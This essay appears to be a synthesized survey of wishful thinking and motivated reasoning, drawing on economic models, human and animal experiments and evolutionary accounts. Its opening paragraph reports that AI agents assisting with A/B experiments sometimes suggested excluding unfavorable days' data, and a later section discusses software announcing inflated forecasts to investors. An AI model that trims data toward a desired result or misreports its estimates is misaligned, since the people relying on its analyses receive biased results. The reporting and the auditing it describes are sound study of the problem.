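Reviewing an agent's whole analysis can help catch motivated reasoning. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help a company test changes to its product. Experimenters want positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested removing readings from unfavorable days. The team now audits completed sessions for signs that someone searched through time periods or measures for a significant result, or excluded data after seeing it. Each extra analysis used to take an analyst's time, which limited how long people could search, but agents can now run more analyses with almost no human effort.

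When research takes little effort, it is also easier to look for evidence against a claim. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using research agents to try to disprove claims instead of producing more positive results. But an agent rewarded only for finding flaws could become biased against the claims it tests, so someone still has to judge its objections.

Miao and colleagues propose recording every analysis and comparing the reported result with all those that pass review. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of the results that human researchers had reported, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5% of this collection. The comparison can include only analyses that some agent ran. To reduce this problem, they used agents with opposing beliefs as well as neutral ones, because a neutral agent might never try some of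 the analyses that an agent with a stated belief would.

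## When a hopeful belief benefits the one who holds it

An agent that could keep its wishes out of its forecasts might still do better with some hopeful beliefs. A hopeful belief can be pleasant to hold, can get a reluctant person to start work, and can sometimes bring about the success it predicts. But not every agent could benefit in these ways, and sometimes an accurate belief would do just as well.

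### Enjoying the future in advance

People look forward to holidays and dread going to the dentist. Brunnermeier and Parker build an economic theory of belief on this fact in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). In their model, a person's happiness today includes the happiness they expect later, calculated with the probabilities they believe. The same probabilities guide their actions, so nobody can enjoy expecting to be rich while saving as if they will be poor. The optimal beliefs produce the most happiness on average over a lifetime.

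Suppose the evidence suggests that a café will have 100 customers tomorrow. Tonight the owner gets $2 worth of pleasure from each customer they expect, and a forecast that is wrong by m customers costs m²/10 dollars in badly planned food. Expecting one customer too many brings $2 of extra pleasure and costs 10 cents. Expecting ten too many brings $20 and costs $10, which gives the largest possible net gain. At twenty too many, the cost cancels the extra pleasure. Small errors do little harm because a plan close to the best one works almost as well, so even a faint pleasure in anticipation makes some optimism worthwhile.

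The theory allows people to be hopeful about different things. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset does well 75% of the time. In equilibrium, 78% of investors put that chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Both groups are too hopeful about their own bets.

Brunnermeier and Parker say explicitly that this result depends on expectations affecting present happiness. Otherwise, accurate beliefs would be best. In their main model, when a false belief changes what someone does, the change only does harm. A café owner who took no pleasure in anticipation should therefore expect 100 customers.

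It is also unclear how a mind could choose its beliefs this way. Some part of the owner's mind has to know that the evidence points to 100, work out how much harm each error would do, and hide this from the rest of the mind. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, describe such a person as having a divided self. Brunnermeier and Parker say the process is unconscious, and suggest that people may start with a hopeful belief and correct it only when a mistake would do serious harm. That would save a bounded agent some thought, but it doesn't explain why the initial belief is hopeful.

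### The price of departing from the evidence

In Caplin and Leahy's own model, people choose the beliefs that make their prospects most pleasant, but pay a mental cost for contradicting the evidence. They maximize

expected utility under the chosen belief − λ × distance from the evidence,

where λ measures how hard it is to distort a belief. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the evidence gives outcome s a probability of p(s), and the outcome is worth u(s), the chosen probability is proportional to

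p(s) · exp(u(s)/λ).

Suppose someone has an even chance of gaining 1 or nothing. With λ = 1, they will estimate their chance of winning at 73%. Compared with an accurate 50%, this adds 0.23 to their pleasure from the expected gain and carries a mental penalty of 0.11. Going up to 88% would add another 0.15 to the pleasure but 0.22 to the penalty. If beliefs were easier to distort, with λ = 0.5, they would choose 88%.

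The formula leaves impossible events impossible and hardly changes very unlikely ones. With λ = 1, a 1% chance of gaining 1 becomes 2.7%. The formula distorts beliefs most when the outcome is uncertain, so people in this model like uncertainty and may put things off to keep it. In Caplin and Leahy's example, a task costs 1 today. Tomorrow it is equally likely to cost 0.5, if the person is free, or 2, if they are busy, so waiting costs 1.25 on average. With λ = 1, the person puts the chance of being free at 82%, expects waiting to cost 0.77, and so waits.

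A planner that assumes it has reached its goal distorts probabilities by the same formula, but because of a fault in its calculations, which requires no feelings. Varying the size of a prize therefore can't show whether human wishful thinking comes from a similar fault or from the enjoyment of hopeful beliefs. Varying the delay before people learn the outcome might, because people who distort beliefs to enjoy them should do so less when they will learn the outcome immediately.

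Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, extend the model to other measures of distance and show that wishful thinkers act as if they like risk. With one measure, based on squared differences, they value an option at

average payoff + variance / (4λ).

An even chance of 1 or nothing has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. With λ = 1, this gamble is worth 0.5625 to them, so they prefer it to a guaranteed 0.55.

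The choice of measure also affects how unrealistic beliefs can become. With some measures, people give zero probability to bad outcomes that could well happen, and with others they give some probability to a wonderful outcome that the evidence rules out. Burgh and Melo's (2025) companion paper, *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, assumes that people can freely multiply any probability by up to a fixed limit. If the limit is two, they ignore the worse half of the possible outcomes. The tidy limits in Caplin and Leahy's model therefore come from an assumption about how hard it is for people to distort their beliefs, which only experiments can check.

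### What anxiety does to judgment

Brunnermeier and Parker's theory holds that the harm from bad decisions limits optimism, so paying people to be accurate should reduce it. Caplin and Leahy's theory holds that optimism is limited mainly by the evidence, in which case clearer evidence should reduce it. Engelmann and colleagues varied both the payment for accuracy and the clarity of the evidence in experiments on people who faced electric shocks or losses.

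In the first experiment, participants saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of the two directions, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. Across the four experiments in the 2022 working paper, participants correctly identified 78.0% of the safe patterns and 69.7% of the threatening ones.

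In the second experiment, accuracy was 71.2% in rounds with no possible loss. It fell to 60.3% when the pattern on the screen could lead to a loss, and rose to 77.0% when only the other pattern could. Fear might have distracted participants and caused the drop, but distraction can't explain the rise. They seem to have leaned toward the comforting answer, which was sometimes right.

Clearer evidence reduced the bias. In the first experiment, the gap between safe and threatening patterns was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns and 2.4 for the easiest. Paying people for accuracy mostly didn't reduce the bias. When the bonus for a correct answer rose from 10 pence to £8 in the second experiment, people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they were just as biased.

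In the fourth experiment, people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could find the answer by counting. A higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, and made them more accurate. The bonus seems to have worked by leading them to get better evidence, rather than by making them weigh the comfort of a false belief against its cost.

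These results fit better with the idea that evidence limits wishful thinking than with the idea that people trade comfort against accuracy. But neither theory easily explains why raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious without significantly increasing their bias, since a larger loss should make a comforting belief more valuable. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception may be more like an automatic process that goes as far as the evidence allows.

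The published version of the study (2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. Engelmann and colleagues found that wishful thinking disappeared when the patterns could lead to gains instead of losses, which suggests people were escaping dread rather than enjoying hope. Other experiments have found wishful thinking about gains, including one in Mayraz's *Wishful Thinking* (2013) that paid people according to the future value of a financial asset. So there is better evidence that people distort beliefs to reduce fear than that they do it for pleasure.

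### Beliefs as unconscious decisions

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if God exists. Rigoli proposes that the brain forms ordinary beliefs in much the same way, but unconsciously. It first uses the evidence to estimate how probable each hypothesis is. It then estimates the value of accepting each one, allowing for the chance of being wrong, and the person consciously believes the one with the highest value.

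Suppose that, given the evidence, someone has a 20% chance of having a serious illness. Wrongly believing they are ill does 1 unit of harm through needless worry, and wrongly believing they are healthy does 10 units through missed treatment. A correct belief does no harm. On average, believing they are ill does 0.8 units of harm and believing they are healthy does 2, so they come to believe they are ill.

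This is the opposite of wishful thinking, and Rigoli's model predicts no general optimism. The person would rather be healthy, but being healthy is equally good whichever belief they hold, so this preference doesn't affect which belief they choose. The choice is affected only by how bad each kind of mistake would be.

As evidence, Rigoli cites a 2009 study by Adam Harris and colleagues. Participants read about a child who picked and ate apples in an orchard where some of the fruit was deadly, and estimated the chance that the child would pick a poisonous one. They gave higher estimates if the child's father could respond to their estimate by building a fence. However, someone whose estimate might save a child has good reason to exaggerate it, so the study may show how people choose what to report rather than what to believe.

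The model can also accommodate wishful thinking if the value of believing one is healthy includes the comfort of that belief. Rigoli admits that the model's flexibility leaves it partly open to the criticism that it explains everything after the fact.

An agent that acts on probabilities would gain nothing from letting the harm of possible mistakes shape its beliefs. If seeing a doctor is a burden of 1 and early treatment of an illness is a benefit of 10, the visit is worthwhile at a 20% chance of illness, and the person can go while still thinking they are probably healthy. Only an agent that must settle on one hypothesis and act as if it were certain needs its beliefs to reflect how harmful each mistake would be.

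### Getting oneself to start

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), describe how confidence can benefit people by changing what they do. People with imperfect willpower often fail to do things they think are worth doing, and confidence in their abilities can make up for this.

Suppose applying for a scholarship takes effort worth 40 and the scholarship is worth 100. A student with a 50% chance should apply, because the average gain is 10. But when the time comes to do the work, the student counts future rewards at only 60% of their value. The application then seems worth 30, which is less than the effort, so they put it off. If they believed their chance was 70%, it would seem worth 42, and they would apply. Overestimating their chance by 20 percentage points gains them 10 on average. A student with the same belief but a real chance of 30% would apply and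 lose 10 on average.

*Self-Confidence*, an earlier version of the work by Tirole and Bénabou, describes people building up the self-esteem of their future selves so that those selves procrastinate less. One way is to forget bad news, but people who know they tend to forget bad news should be less reassured when they can't remember any.

Suppose half of all students have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, and the weaker ones learn this from a bad practice result. If all students forget bad results, and know that they do, each will estimate a 70% chance and apply. But if the better students' chance is only 70%, each student will estimate 60%, value the application at 36, and not apply. The better students would have applied if no one forgot bad results. Bénabou and Tirole likewise conclude that positive thinking can be self-defeating.

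In both cases the students' estimates are right on average, because the weaker students' optimism balances the stronger ones' pessimism. The students are too optimistic on average only if they don't allow for their forgetting. In the first case, they would then all believe they had a 90% chance.

A student could also solve the problem without any false belief. If they promise to pay a friend $15 if they don't apply, and a dollar is worth one unit of effort, they lose 15 units by not applying. By their impatient reckoning, applying is a net loss of only 10, so they apply while still estimating a 50% chance.

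### Whether depressed people see more clearly

If people need illusions to stay motivated, those who have lost their motivation may see the world more accurately. Psychologists call this idea depressive realism, and it became famous through experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, saw whether a green light came on, and estimated how much control they had over it. When the light came on often but they had no control over it, students who weren't depressed overestimated their control, while depressed students were more accurate.

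Later research found a much weaker pattern. A 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies by Michael Moore and David Fresco found only a very small difference between depressed and non-depressed people, and both groups were too positive on average. In 2022, Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the button task with 248 people online and 134 students. Online, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more, the reverse of the original result. Among the students, depression made little difference.

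Burgh and Melo cite a different kind of evidence, a 2014 study by Christoph Korn and colleagues in which it was mainly depressed people who followed objective probabilities. The study measured how people revise their estimates of future misfortunes. Critics of this method have shown that it can make unbiased reasoners appear optimistic.

The link between depression and accuracy has failed to replicate, which removes what looked like a striking example of accuracy reducing people's motivation. Even a reliable link wouldn't have shown that effect, since depression could cause both accuracy and low motivation. The failed replication doesn't refute Bénabou and Tirole's model, because the model concerns people who would procrastinate without extra confidence.

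### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the philosopher William James imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap, unlike any they have attempted before. Confidence would steady the climber's feet, while doubt would make the climber hesitate until exhausted, then jump and fall.

Suppose a climber who believes they will probably make a leap jumps at once and has an 80% chance of succeeding, while one who doubts it waits too long and has a 10% chance. If each estimates their own chance at that figure, both would be calibrated over many such leaps. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which belief to hold, but a climber who wants to live has a good reason to choose confidence.

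The philosopher David Velleman, who was mainly interested in intentions, called this kind of latitude "epistemic freedom" in a 1989 paper. Someone deciding between tea and coffee can correctly believe that they will have tea, or that they will have coffee, because they will have whichever one they come to believe they will have. Rae Langton has objected that forming a belief ahead of the evidence is a kind of faith. But the climber in the numerical example does have evidence if they know how each belief would affect the leap. They still aren't free to believe just anything, because both estimates are wrong if the gap is too wide for anyone to jump.

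More generally, let f(b) be the real chance of success when the agent believes the chance is b. An accurate belief is one for which

b = f(b).

The climber has two such beliefs, 80% and 10%. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used this idea to show that a public forecast can be right even though people react to it. A pollster can allow for the voters who will switch sides after reading the poll, as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the result. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues showed that when a machine-learning model changes the data it predicts, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

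Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can lead it to choose the worse of two self-fulfilling beliefs. Under the logarithmic score, the climber's 80% belief scores −0.50 on average and the 10% belief scores −0.33, because a fall that is 90% likely is easier to predict than a success that is 80% likely. A forecaster trying only to maximize its score would therefore give the climber the 10% belief. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that scoring rules that normally reward honesty can stop doing so when a forecast affects what it predicts.

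Self-fulfilment can also favor a belief that is too optimistic. Suppose each extra percentage point of confidence improves the climber's footing, so that

f(b) = 0.3 + 0.6b.

Suppose a climber's confidence raises their chance of success, and 75% is the only belief that matches the chance it produces. A climber who is certain of success has a 90% chance, so they are overconfident by ten points but more likely to survive than the accurate climber. Confidence can also do harm, as when a student who is sure of passing an exam stops studying.

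A climbing robot would usually need neither kind of belief to succeed. It could calculate that its chance of success is 80% if it jumps now and 10% if it waits, and decide to jump. Its forecast of 80% would then result from that decision. The robot could gain from believing more than the evidence supports only if the forecast improved its chances in some other way, as confidence steadies a person's feet.

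### An agent without feelings or weakness of will

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, optimism benefits an agent only if the agent's objective counts its own expectations, as it does for someone who enjoys or dreads the future. A robot without feelings could also have such an objective. If a delivery robot earned points every evening for the number of parcels it expected to deliver the next day, it could earn more by expecting too many. Its designers could prevent this by awarding points only for parcels it delivers.

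The motivational benefit disappears if the agent's later choices follow the same values as its earlier plans. A machine that planned only a few steps ahead could have a version of the student's problem if the reward for a task came after those steps. Overestimating its chance of success might keep it working. But if it can store a separate score for choosing actions, its designers could add a bonus for progress to that score and leave its forecast unchanged.

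An agent with no feelings or weakness of will can still benefit from a self-fulfilling belief. Suppose investors fund a company only when its planning software predicts success. Predicting an 80% chance of success may attract the money that makes the prediction accurate, while predicting 10% may also prove accurate because it keeps the money away, so neither prediction need be too optimistic. If a still higher figure would attract more money, the software could announce it while privately using an accurate one. Believing the false figure would help only if investors could detect the difference between what the software announced and what it believed. The theory that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others relies on the same premise.

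## Evolutionary explanations and the evidence from other animals

Several explanations hold that natural selection favored biased beliefs because they helped our ancestors. According to one, if listeners can sense when someone doesn't believe what they are saying, a speaker who has fooled themselves will be more convincing than a liar. Each explanation depends on conditions, such as having an audience to persuade, that may not apply to an animal or a machine. The main opposing view is that motivated reasoning never helped anyone and is a recent accident of the human brain, in which case other animals should lack it.

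### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people hide the truth from themselves to hide it better from others. Liars may look nervous or hesitate, and they have to remember what they really think. Someone who believes a flattering falsehood avoids these problems, but risks acting on it.

A person can deceive themselves without intending to deceive anyone, for example by selecting favorable evidence and then forgetting having done so. Intentional self-deception is puzzling because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* points out, a person who knows they are using a deceitful strategy shouldn't be taken in by it.

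Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested Trivers's theory with 288 people, who took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and the payment rules rewarded honest estimates. Accurate estimates would average 50%, but those expecting an interview averaged 62.0% and the others 57.8%. This difference lost statistical significance without one unusually modest person who wasn't expecting an interview, but a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

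The experiment also tested whether candidates' confidence raised interviewers' estimates of them. Before the interviews, each candidate saw a colored ball that had a 75% chance of correctly indicating whether they were in the top two. Some people therefore became more confident than others who had done equally well. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points. At that rate, the extra 4.2 points of confidence in the first experiment would raise an interviewer's estimate by only 1.3 points.

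Candidates said one sentence stating their chance of being in the top two. About half of the benefit of confidence came from the number they stated, and a good liar could have gained that half without believing the number. The other half seems to have come from how they looked and sounded, which is the part Trivers's theory depends on.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. But self-deception may not hide everything. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* reports that people who were unsure how well they had done still showed skin responses like those of liars, and speculates that they had partly deceived themselves.

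Trivers's explanation applies only to agents that have to persuade others and can't fully control what they reveal, so it doesn't apply to an animal foraging alone.

### Reasoning as a way to win arguments

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. On this theory, people look for arguments that support their own side because these help them persuade, and they depend on opponents to find the rest.

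This theory differs from Trivers's because the bias is in the search for arguments, and nobody has to believe anything false for it to work. The bias can even help groups reason well. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about 9% of individuals solved the card-turning task, compared with about 75% of groups that discussed it. But the theory also implies that people should judge other people's arguments fairly, which fits less well with Taber and Lodge's finding that students listed many more criticisms of arguments they disagreed with.

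Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people at four international debating competitions. The organizers assigned sides at random, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the two sides already differed by 7.2 percentage points in how likely they thought factual statements useful to one side were to be true. They also differed by 5.9 points on the chance that a given side would win most of the other debates on the same question.

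Hearing both sides for an hour barely changed this. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, while the gap in confidence grew to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. But the way debaters divided money between charities showed little sign that their own side had persuaded them before the debate. Overall, the effects were about 21% as large as the average in laboratory studies.

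These debaters had little reason to hide insincerity, since everyone knew that sides were assigned at random. A biased search for arguments therefore fits the results better than Trivers's theory does. Debaters prepared more arguments for their own side and seem not to have fully allowed for this when forming their opinions. Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side also scored higher, but they may have known better arguments for that side.

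A debater who kept track of how they had chosen their arguments could argue just as well and still estimate accurately how likely their side was to be right. In a bounded agent, the biased belief may therefore be a side effect of the search for supporting arguments, even if evolution favored that search.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced in 2000, doesn't require an audience. A smoke detector that sometimes reacts to burnt toast is better than one that misses a fire. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) argues that evolution shaped human judgment in the same way, so that people tend to make whichever mistake was less harmful to their ancestors.

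In one example, an animal sees something in the grass that could be a stick or a snake. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and the animal loses 1 unit by moving away and 50 by letting a snake get close. It should move away even if what it sees is five times as typical of a stick as of a snake, which puts the chance of a snake at about 2%.

The theory predicts optimism about some things and fear of others, so it gives no reason to expect general optimism. The title of Haselton and Nettle's paper, "The Paranoid Optimist", reflects this mixture. They also consider a woman judging whether a man will stay to help raise a child. If 60% of men would stay, missing a committed partner does 5 units of harm and being deserted does 30, then before judging that he will stay, she should require evidence that is four times as common among men who stay as among men who leave.

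It is less clear that these are errors of belief. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true, so their animal "believes" in the snake when it moves away. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that an animal with accurate beliefs would move away too. If a miss costs z times as much as a false alarm, it should act whenever the probability of danger is above

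1 / (1 + z).

When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1% probability. McKay and Efferson illustrate this with the actor George Clooney, who in their example loses so little from a rejection that he approaches any woman with more than a 1% chance of being interested. If he correctly believes that 2% of women are interested, he will approach all of them and be rejected 98% of the time without having any false beliefs.

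The same reply applies to perception. People judge that an approaching sound will reach them sooner than it does, and Haselton and Nettle explain this bias by the danger of being ready too late. McKay and Efferson point out that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early.

### When a bounded brain might store the bias as a belief

McKay and Efferson conclude that biased beliefs can be useful only if something prevents the brain from having accurate ones. They mention the possibility that the necessary neural circuits require too many resources. But many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists of separate specialized parts. This view weakens the argument, because evolution could then adjust each part without disturbing the others.

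A limit on how the brain turns estimates into actions could have the same effect. Suppose an animal always acts on whatever it thinks is more likely than not, and can't change this rule for snakes alone. If it overestimated the odds of a snake by a factor of 50, it would treat a true probability of 2% as about 50%, and so would start to move away at the right point. An observer could not distinguish this animal from one with accurate beliefs and a lower threshold.

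The difference appears when the animal uses the same estimate for another decision. Suppose the true chance of a snake is 5%, a bite does 50 units of harm, and abandoning a water hole does 20. The expected harm from staying is 2.5, so the animal should stay. With the inflated odds, it would put the chance of a snake at 72% and the expected harm at 36, and wrongly leave.

A bounded brain is therefore most likely to store the bias as a belief when it uses an estimate for only one decision, the consequences of that decision have stayed the same for many generations, and its rule for acting is hard to adjust. A false belief does more harm to an agent that uses one world model for many purposes, and such an agent benefits more from keeping its estimates separate from its thresholds for acting.

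### Overconfidence in contests

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, describe a contest in which false beliefs about oneself can spread. Two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual takes it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each individual misjudges its rival's strength somewhat, and claims the resource only if it thinks it is stronger.

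Suppose the resource is worth 10 and a fight costs 5. An individual that is probably a little weaker than its rival might find that the rival gives way 40% of the time, while it wins a fight 20% of the time and loses one 40% of the time. Claiming the resource then gains it

0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3

on average. An unbiased individual would give up that gain, because it claims only when it thinks it is stronger. An overconfident one would take it.

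In the simplest version of the model, everyone overrates or underrates their rival by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If r is more than 1.5 times c, the only stable population consists of individuals that overrate themselves by exactly that amount. If r is between a third of c and 1.5 times c, a stable population can mix overconfident and underconfident individuals, or can be unbiased if the misjudgments are small enough. If r is less than a third of c, underconfident individuals can take over the population. When Johnson and Fowler let the errors follow a bell curve instead, overconfidence evolved whenever r was above about 0.7 times c, and underconfidence evolved below that. In both versions, more uncertainty about rivals led to larger biases.

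These individuals don't benefit from bluffing, because rivals can't see how confident they are. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) adds bluffing to a similar contest and finds that it can evolve together with overconfidence.

However, Johnson and Fowler's result depends on their rule for claiming a resource, under which individuals compare strengths but never weigh the resource's value against the harm from a fight. An individual that did so could correctly think it was the weaker one and still claim the resource in the example above. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their rule imitates such a calculation, and they suggest that evolution may have favored it because it takes less thought. In this model, then, overconfidence substitutes for a calculation that an agent with a little more computing power could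 do.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues argue in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that this kind of explanation and Trivers's are both incomplete because neither adequately distinguishes biased thinking from biased results. A brain can combine a biased estimate with a rule that compensates for it and still act as well as possible.

### Which false beliefs could have been useful

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett reviewed false beliefs that might have evolved because they were useful, using three demanding criteria. The belief must have been useful regularly, not just through an occasional lucky mistake. It must be a real belief, so a policy of jumping away from sticks in case they are snakes doesn't count. And it must be useful in itself, rather than a by-product of something else that was useful.

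Of the beliefs they considered, only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favorable views of oneself and one's prospects, met all the criteria. The second criterion rules out much of the evidence for error management, since cautious behavior doesn't show that anyone has a false belief. The third would rule out the debaters' beliefs if they are only a side effect of searching for arguments.

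The claim that positive illusions are beneficial depends on evidence that the illusions cause the benefits. Healthy and successful people may think well of themselves because their lives are going well, and hopeful people may try harder without overestimating their chances.

### An accident or a default

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* rejects the idea that motivated reasoning evolved to help people negotiate with each other. According to the post, this explanation fits some cases, such as someone who is two hours late to pick up their partner and talks themselves into thinking the delay was justified. But someone who stays up late playing Civilization has nobody to convince, and people also invent excuses when an apology would obviously serve them better.

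*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* describes self-deception that doesn't seem to depend on impressing anyone. Participants who had seen the answers to one test expected to do well on later tests without them. The 19 who were most prone to self-deception in general predicted an average score of 6.6 on the second test but averaged 4.8. By the fourth test, their predictions were nearly accurate. People who cared more about making a good impression did not overestimate their scores more than others did.

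The post argues instead that motivated reasoning made our ancestors less successful. It argues that evolution hasn't removed the habit and that the human brain should still have many faults, since the brain has changed quickly, people still differ greatly in intelligence, and humans are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could have built a civilization.

The post explains this fault by proposing that the brain has two planners. An old one looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one, which may be unique to humans, considers long-term consequences. The old planner tries out thoughts on the rest of the brain until something pleasant follows. Neither planner evolved to deceive the other, but once the newer one could stop the game of Civilization, the old one began to find thoughts that would satisfy the newer planner, such as the idea that half an hour less sleep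 won't matter.

The post's argument depends on the fault being recent, but that may not be enough. A standard approximation in population genetics gives about 2,000 generations, or roughly 50,000 years, for a mutation with a 1% advantage to spread through a population of 10,000. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If general long-range planning is equally old, evolution has had time to remove a fault that reduces fitness by about 1%, provided that a suitable mutation appeared. The argument may therefore also depend on the fault being hard to fix.

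That assumption brings it close to the view of Steven Byrnes, who compares motivated reasoning to humans' inability to fly. Nobody needs to explain why humans never evolved the ability to fly, because no small genetic change would have given them wings without causing other problems. Byrnes thinks motivated reasoning is similarly hard to remove from a brain that plans by looking for thoughts that seem good.

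In this comparison, checking thoughts fairly is an extra ability, like flight, that this kind of brain lacks. The brain looks for appealing thoughts anyway, so the Civilization player's active search for excuses can still reflect a missing ability. The comparison also allows for exceptions, since birds did evolve flight, and some other kind of brain or machine might reason without this bias.

Another commenter sees a benefit in motivated reasoning, because unjustified confidence can help a person stick to one of two almost equally good options. An agent could get this benefit without unjustified confidence by switching only if the other option looks better by some fixed margin.

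The post says that finding motivated reasoning in many other mammals would be much stronger evidence that it is useful. If the newer planner is unique to humans, such a finding would count against the two-planner theory. But it wouldn't show that motivated reasoning is useful, because Byrnes expects other mammals to have it even if it does them no good. Byrnes also asks how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse engages in motivated reasoning.

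### Optimistic and pessimistic animals

The most common test of optimism in animals comes from a 2004 experiment by Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl. They taught rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to avoid an unpleasant noise by not pressing it when they heard another. Then they played tones in between. Rats whose housing kept changing unpredictably responded more slowly and less often to the in-between tones closest to the one that meant food, as if they thought food was less likely.

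In 2020, Malgorzata Lagisz and colleagues combined 459 results from 71 studies that had used versions of this test on 22 species. They found that animals kept in better conditions responded more optimistically than those kept in worse ones. The overall difference was small, but it was larger when they left out responses to the tones or other signals that the animals had already learned. In 2011, Melissa Bateson and colleagues found a similar effect in honeybees. Bees they had shaken, as if a predator were attacking the hive, were more likely to treat an ambiguous smell as a sign of a bitter taste.

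These tests show that an animal's condition affects how it responds to unclear signals. They don't show that any animal is too optimistic, because an in-between tone usually has no correct meaning. A rat that presses the lever for 60% of such tones is more optimistic than one that presses it for 40%, but either could be right. The rats in unpredictable housing may also have learned, correctly, that good things were less reliable.

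An animal's response also depends on what it thinks is at stake. A rat that dreads the noise more may need to be surer of food before it presses, even if it considers food just as likely. McKay and Efferson describe this difference between beliefs and thresholds. The studies also mostly vary how well an animal lives, rather than how much it wants a particular outcome.

### Monkeys that turn against what they rejected

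People often come to like an option less after rejecting it, which psychologists have explained as a way of justifying the choice. In 2007, Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom tested this on capuchin monkeys. They found three colors of candy that a monkey seemed to like equally, and let it choose between two of them, such as red and blue. If it took red, they offered it a choice between blue and green. The monkeys tended to choose the new color, but not when the experimenters had made the first choice for them.

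The economist M. Keith Chen pointed out that monkeys could do this without changing their preferences at all. Suppose a monkey has slight preferences that the first tests were too crude to detect. If it picks red over blue, three rankings are possible:

1. red, blue, green
2. red, green, blue
3. green, red, blue

Green is above blue in two of the three rankings. If all three are equally likely, a monkey that never changes its mind will choose green two thirds of the time. The problem doesn't arise when the experimenters choose, because their choice gives no information about what the monkey prefers. Chen's criticism also applied to many of the experiments on people.

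Egan, Bloom and Santos answered in 2010 with a test in which children and monkeys first chose between options they couldn't see. Their choices therefore couldn't reflect an existing preference between the options, but both groups still valued the rejected one less afterward. This is better evidence that choosing can change what a monkey wants. However, it concerns preferences rather than beliefs about facts, and it doesn't show that monkeys justify their choices to themselves, since a simple tendency to value rejected options less would produce the same result.

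### Learning from wins and losses

Mice, like people, seem to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Hiroyuki Ohta and colleagues (2021) let mice choose among five options and used the choices to estimate the animals' learning rates. The rate for rewards was about ten times the rate for failures when rewards were scarce, but only about twice as high when rewards were common. A learner with a tenfold difference would eventually estimate a 10% chance of reward at about 53%.

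The mice adjusted in the direction that is better in theory, which people in similar experiments did not clearly do. But the mice remained optimistic even when rewards were common, a setting where pessimism can work better. A habit of repeating the last choice could explain part of the difference in mice, as it could in people.

Recordings from single brain cells suggest another reason for caution. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine cells in mice differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. In 2024, Timothy Muller and colleagues found similar differences in macaque monkeys, among cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in learning and decisions.

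Individual cells can learn faster from rewards than from failures without making the whole animal optimistic. Suppose a reward comes half the time. One cell learns three times as fast from rewards as from failures, another learns equally fast from both, and the last learns a third as fast from rewards as from failures. Their estimates of the chance of a reward will settle at 75%, 50% and 25%. The average is correct, so the brain can still make accurate forecasts, and the spread gives the animal some information about the range of possible rewards.

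### Birds that choose good news

Some birds come closer to avoiding bad news. In 2010, Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall let pigeons choose between two options. One led to food half the time, after a light whose color didn't reveal whether food was coming. The other led to food only 20% of the time, but the color of its light immediately showed whether food would come. The pigeons strongly preferred the second option, though it gave 60% less food on average.

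The pigeons seemed to be attracted to the light that signaled food and to give too little weight to the one that signaled no food. This resembles Byrnes's account of people, in which thoughts that feel good guide attention. But the pigeons may have known exactly what each light meant, so their choice doesn't show that they had false hopes.

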